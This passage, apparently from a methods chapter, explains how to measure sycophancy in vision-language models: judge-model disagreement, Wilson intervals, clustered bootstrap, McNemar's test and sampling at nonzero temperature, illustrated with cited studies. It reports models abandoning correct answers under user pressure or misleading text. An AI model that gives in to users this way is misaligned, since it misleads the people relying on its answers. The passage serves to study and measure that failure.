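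Reasoning can also change how readily a model abstains. In Al Nazi and colleagues' benchmark, reasoning before answering lowered Gemini 2.0's abstention rate on items with three wrong sources from 81.4% to 50.8%. The model also abstained less on items with two wrong sources, so part of the drop reflects a higher threshold for abstaining. The rest reflects a poorer ability to distinguish the two kinds of item, since d′ fell from 1.05 to about 0.72.

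Models trained to reason are not clearly more robust. With Liu and colleagues' distracting hints, two such models of 7 billion parameters, VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA, lost 5.8 and 6.7 points of accuracy, about the same as the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 0.4 points from a starting accuracy of 96.9%, though the results table lists this model as GPT-4o mini and only the text calls it o4-mini. The study also reports that 2.87% of VL-Rethinker's answers went from right to wrong. Accuracy cannot fall by more than that share, so the 5.8-point loss and the 2.87% must come from different runs or different sets of questions.

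### The judge

The choice of judge model can reverse a comparison between two models, even when every judge reads the same replies. Islam and colleagues used three judges to decide whether a model gave in to the user in its reasoning. A Gemini judge found this in 70.1% of GPT-5.4-Mini's replies and 31.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The other two judges averaged 42.5% for GPT and 46.0% for Claude. Claude therefore looked far more resistant than GPT when judged by Gemini, but slightly less resistant on the average of the other two judges.

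Islam and colleagues limited this problem by using the Gemini judge only to break ties. The combined verdicts agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The judges also disagreed less about final answers than about reasoning, which takes subtler judgment to assess.

However, a judge's agreement with people does not show that the answer key is correct. In Lai and Huang's study, a human auditor reviewed 719 of the judge's decisions and accepted 718. The auditor checked whether the judge had compared each reply correctly with the reference answer. Nobody independently checked the reference answers, so a judge that marked "spoon" wrong in the soup question because it didn't match the reference answer would pass the audit.

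### Intervals and repeated cases

Suppose that a model answers 20 questions correctly without misleading text and flips on 12 of them. Its flip rate is 60%, but 20 questions are few. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. With p for the observed share, n for the number of eligible questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

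If a model flips on 12 of 20 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for its flip rate is about 39% to 78%, so it might usually keep its answers or abandon three quarters of them. With 52 flips among 86 questions, the interval would be about 50% to 70%. These sample sizes are realistic, because the chest X-ray models had between 20 and 86 eligible cases each. The Wilson formula also works when none or all of the answers flip. For 0 flips out of 20 it gives 0% to 16%, whereas the simpler textbook formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width.

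The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is false when researchers reuse a question. In Islam and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-Mini had 251 eligible questions, each asked under five forms of pressure, giving 1,255 replies per setting. If these were independent, the 95% interval around its average rate of 43.4% would be about 40.7% to 46.2%. But a model that gives in to one message about an image is likely to give in to the next one too. Islam and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap that drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the replies to each question together, and recalculated the rate 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 39.5% to 47.8%, an interval about 50% wider.

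### Paired tests

Comparing two conditions on the same questions requires a paired test. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with one prompt and 70 of the same 100 with another. The second prompt may have gained 12 correct answers and lost 2, or gained 30 and lost 20. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed, and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is about 0.013 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so the same two accuracies can be good evidence of a difference or hardly any.

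Lai and Huang's comparison of witness reports with final answers is an example of the data the test needs. For GPT-5.1, the arbiter raised the score on 185 cases and lowered it on 13. For Qwen3-VL Instruct, it raised the score on 150 and lowered it on 52, a less one-sided split that can't be seen from the net gain of 20 points alone.

McNemar's test detects only a net change in accuracy, so it does not replace the flip rate or the control for chance flips.

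Running many tests also produces false positives. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies McNemar's test to 26 combinations of model and dataset. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test would appear significant by chance if nothing had changed, so the study adjusts its p-values for the number of tests. After this correction, accuracy on one dataset still fell significantly for every model except Qwen-VL-Max.

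### One answer or many

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. The results so far do not account for this variation. Researchers can suppress it by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model picks its most likely next token at each step. Li and colleagues started from this setting in SIGNPOST-Bench and scored one accepted reply per model and image.

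Scoring only a model's most likely reply can hide how often it gives in to the user. If a model gives in on 20% of its attempts at every question, its most likely reply is still right, and the measured flip rate is 0%. If it gives in on 60% of attempts, the measured rate could be 100%. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 20 replies per question at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated the share in which the model gave in. They compared conditions question by question, because 20 replies to one question are not 20 independent questions.

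More replies and questions narrow the interval around a model's accuracy, but only for that version of the test. In Lai and Huang's main test, resampling the cases puts GPT-5.1's accuracy between 5.6% and 10.3%. On the version with text written by GPT-4o, its accuracy is 68.0%, far outside that range, because the interval accounts for the choice of images but not for who wrote the text. To account for both, researchers would have to sample writers and wordings as they sample questions, and two writers are too few to estimate how much accuracy varies from one to another.
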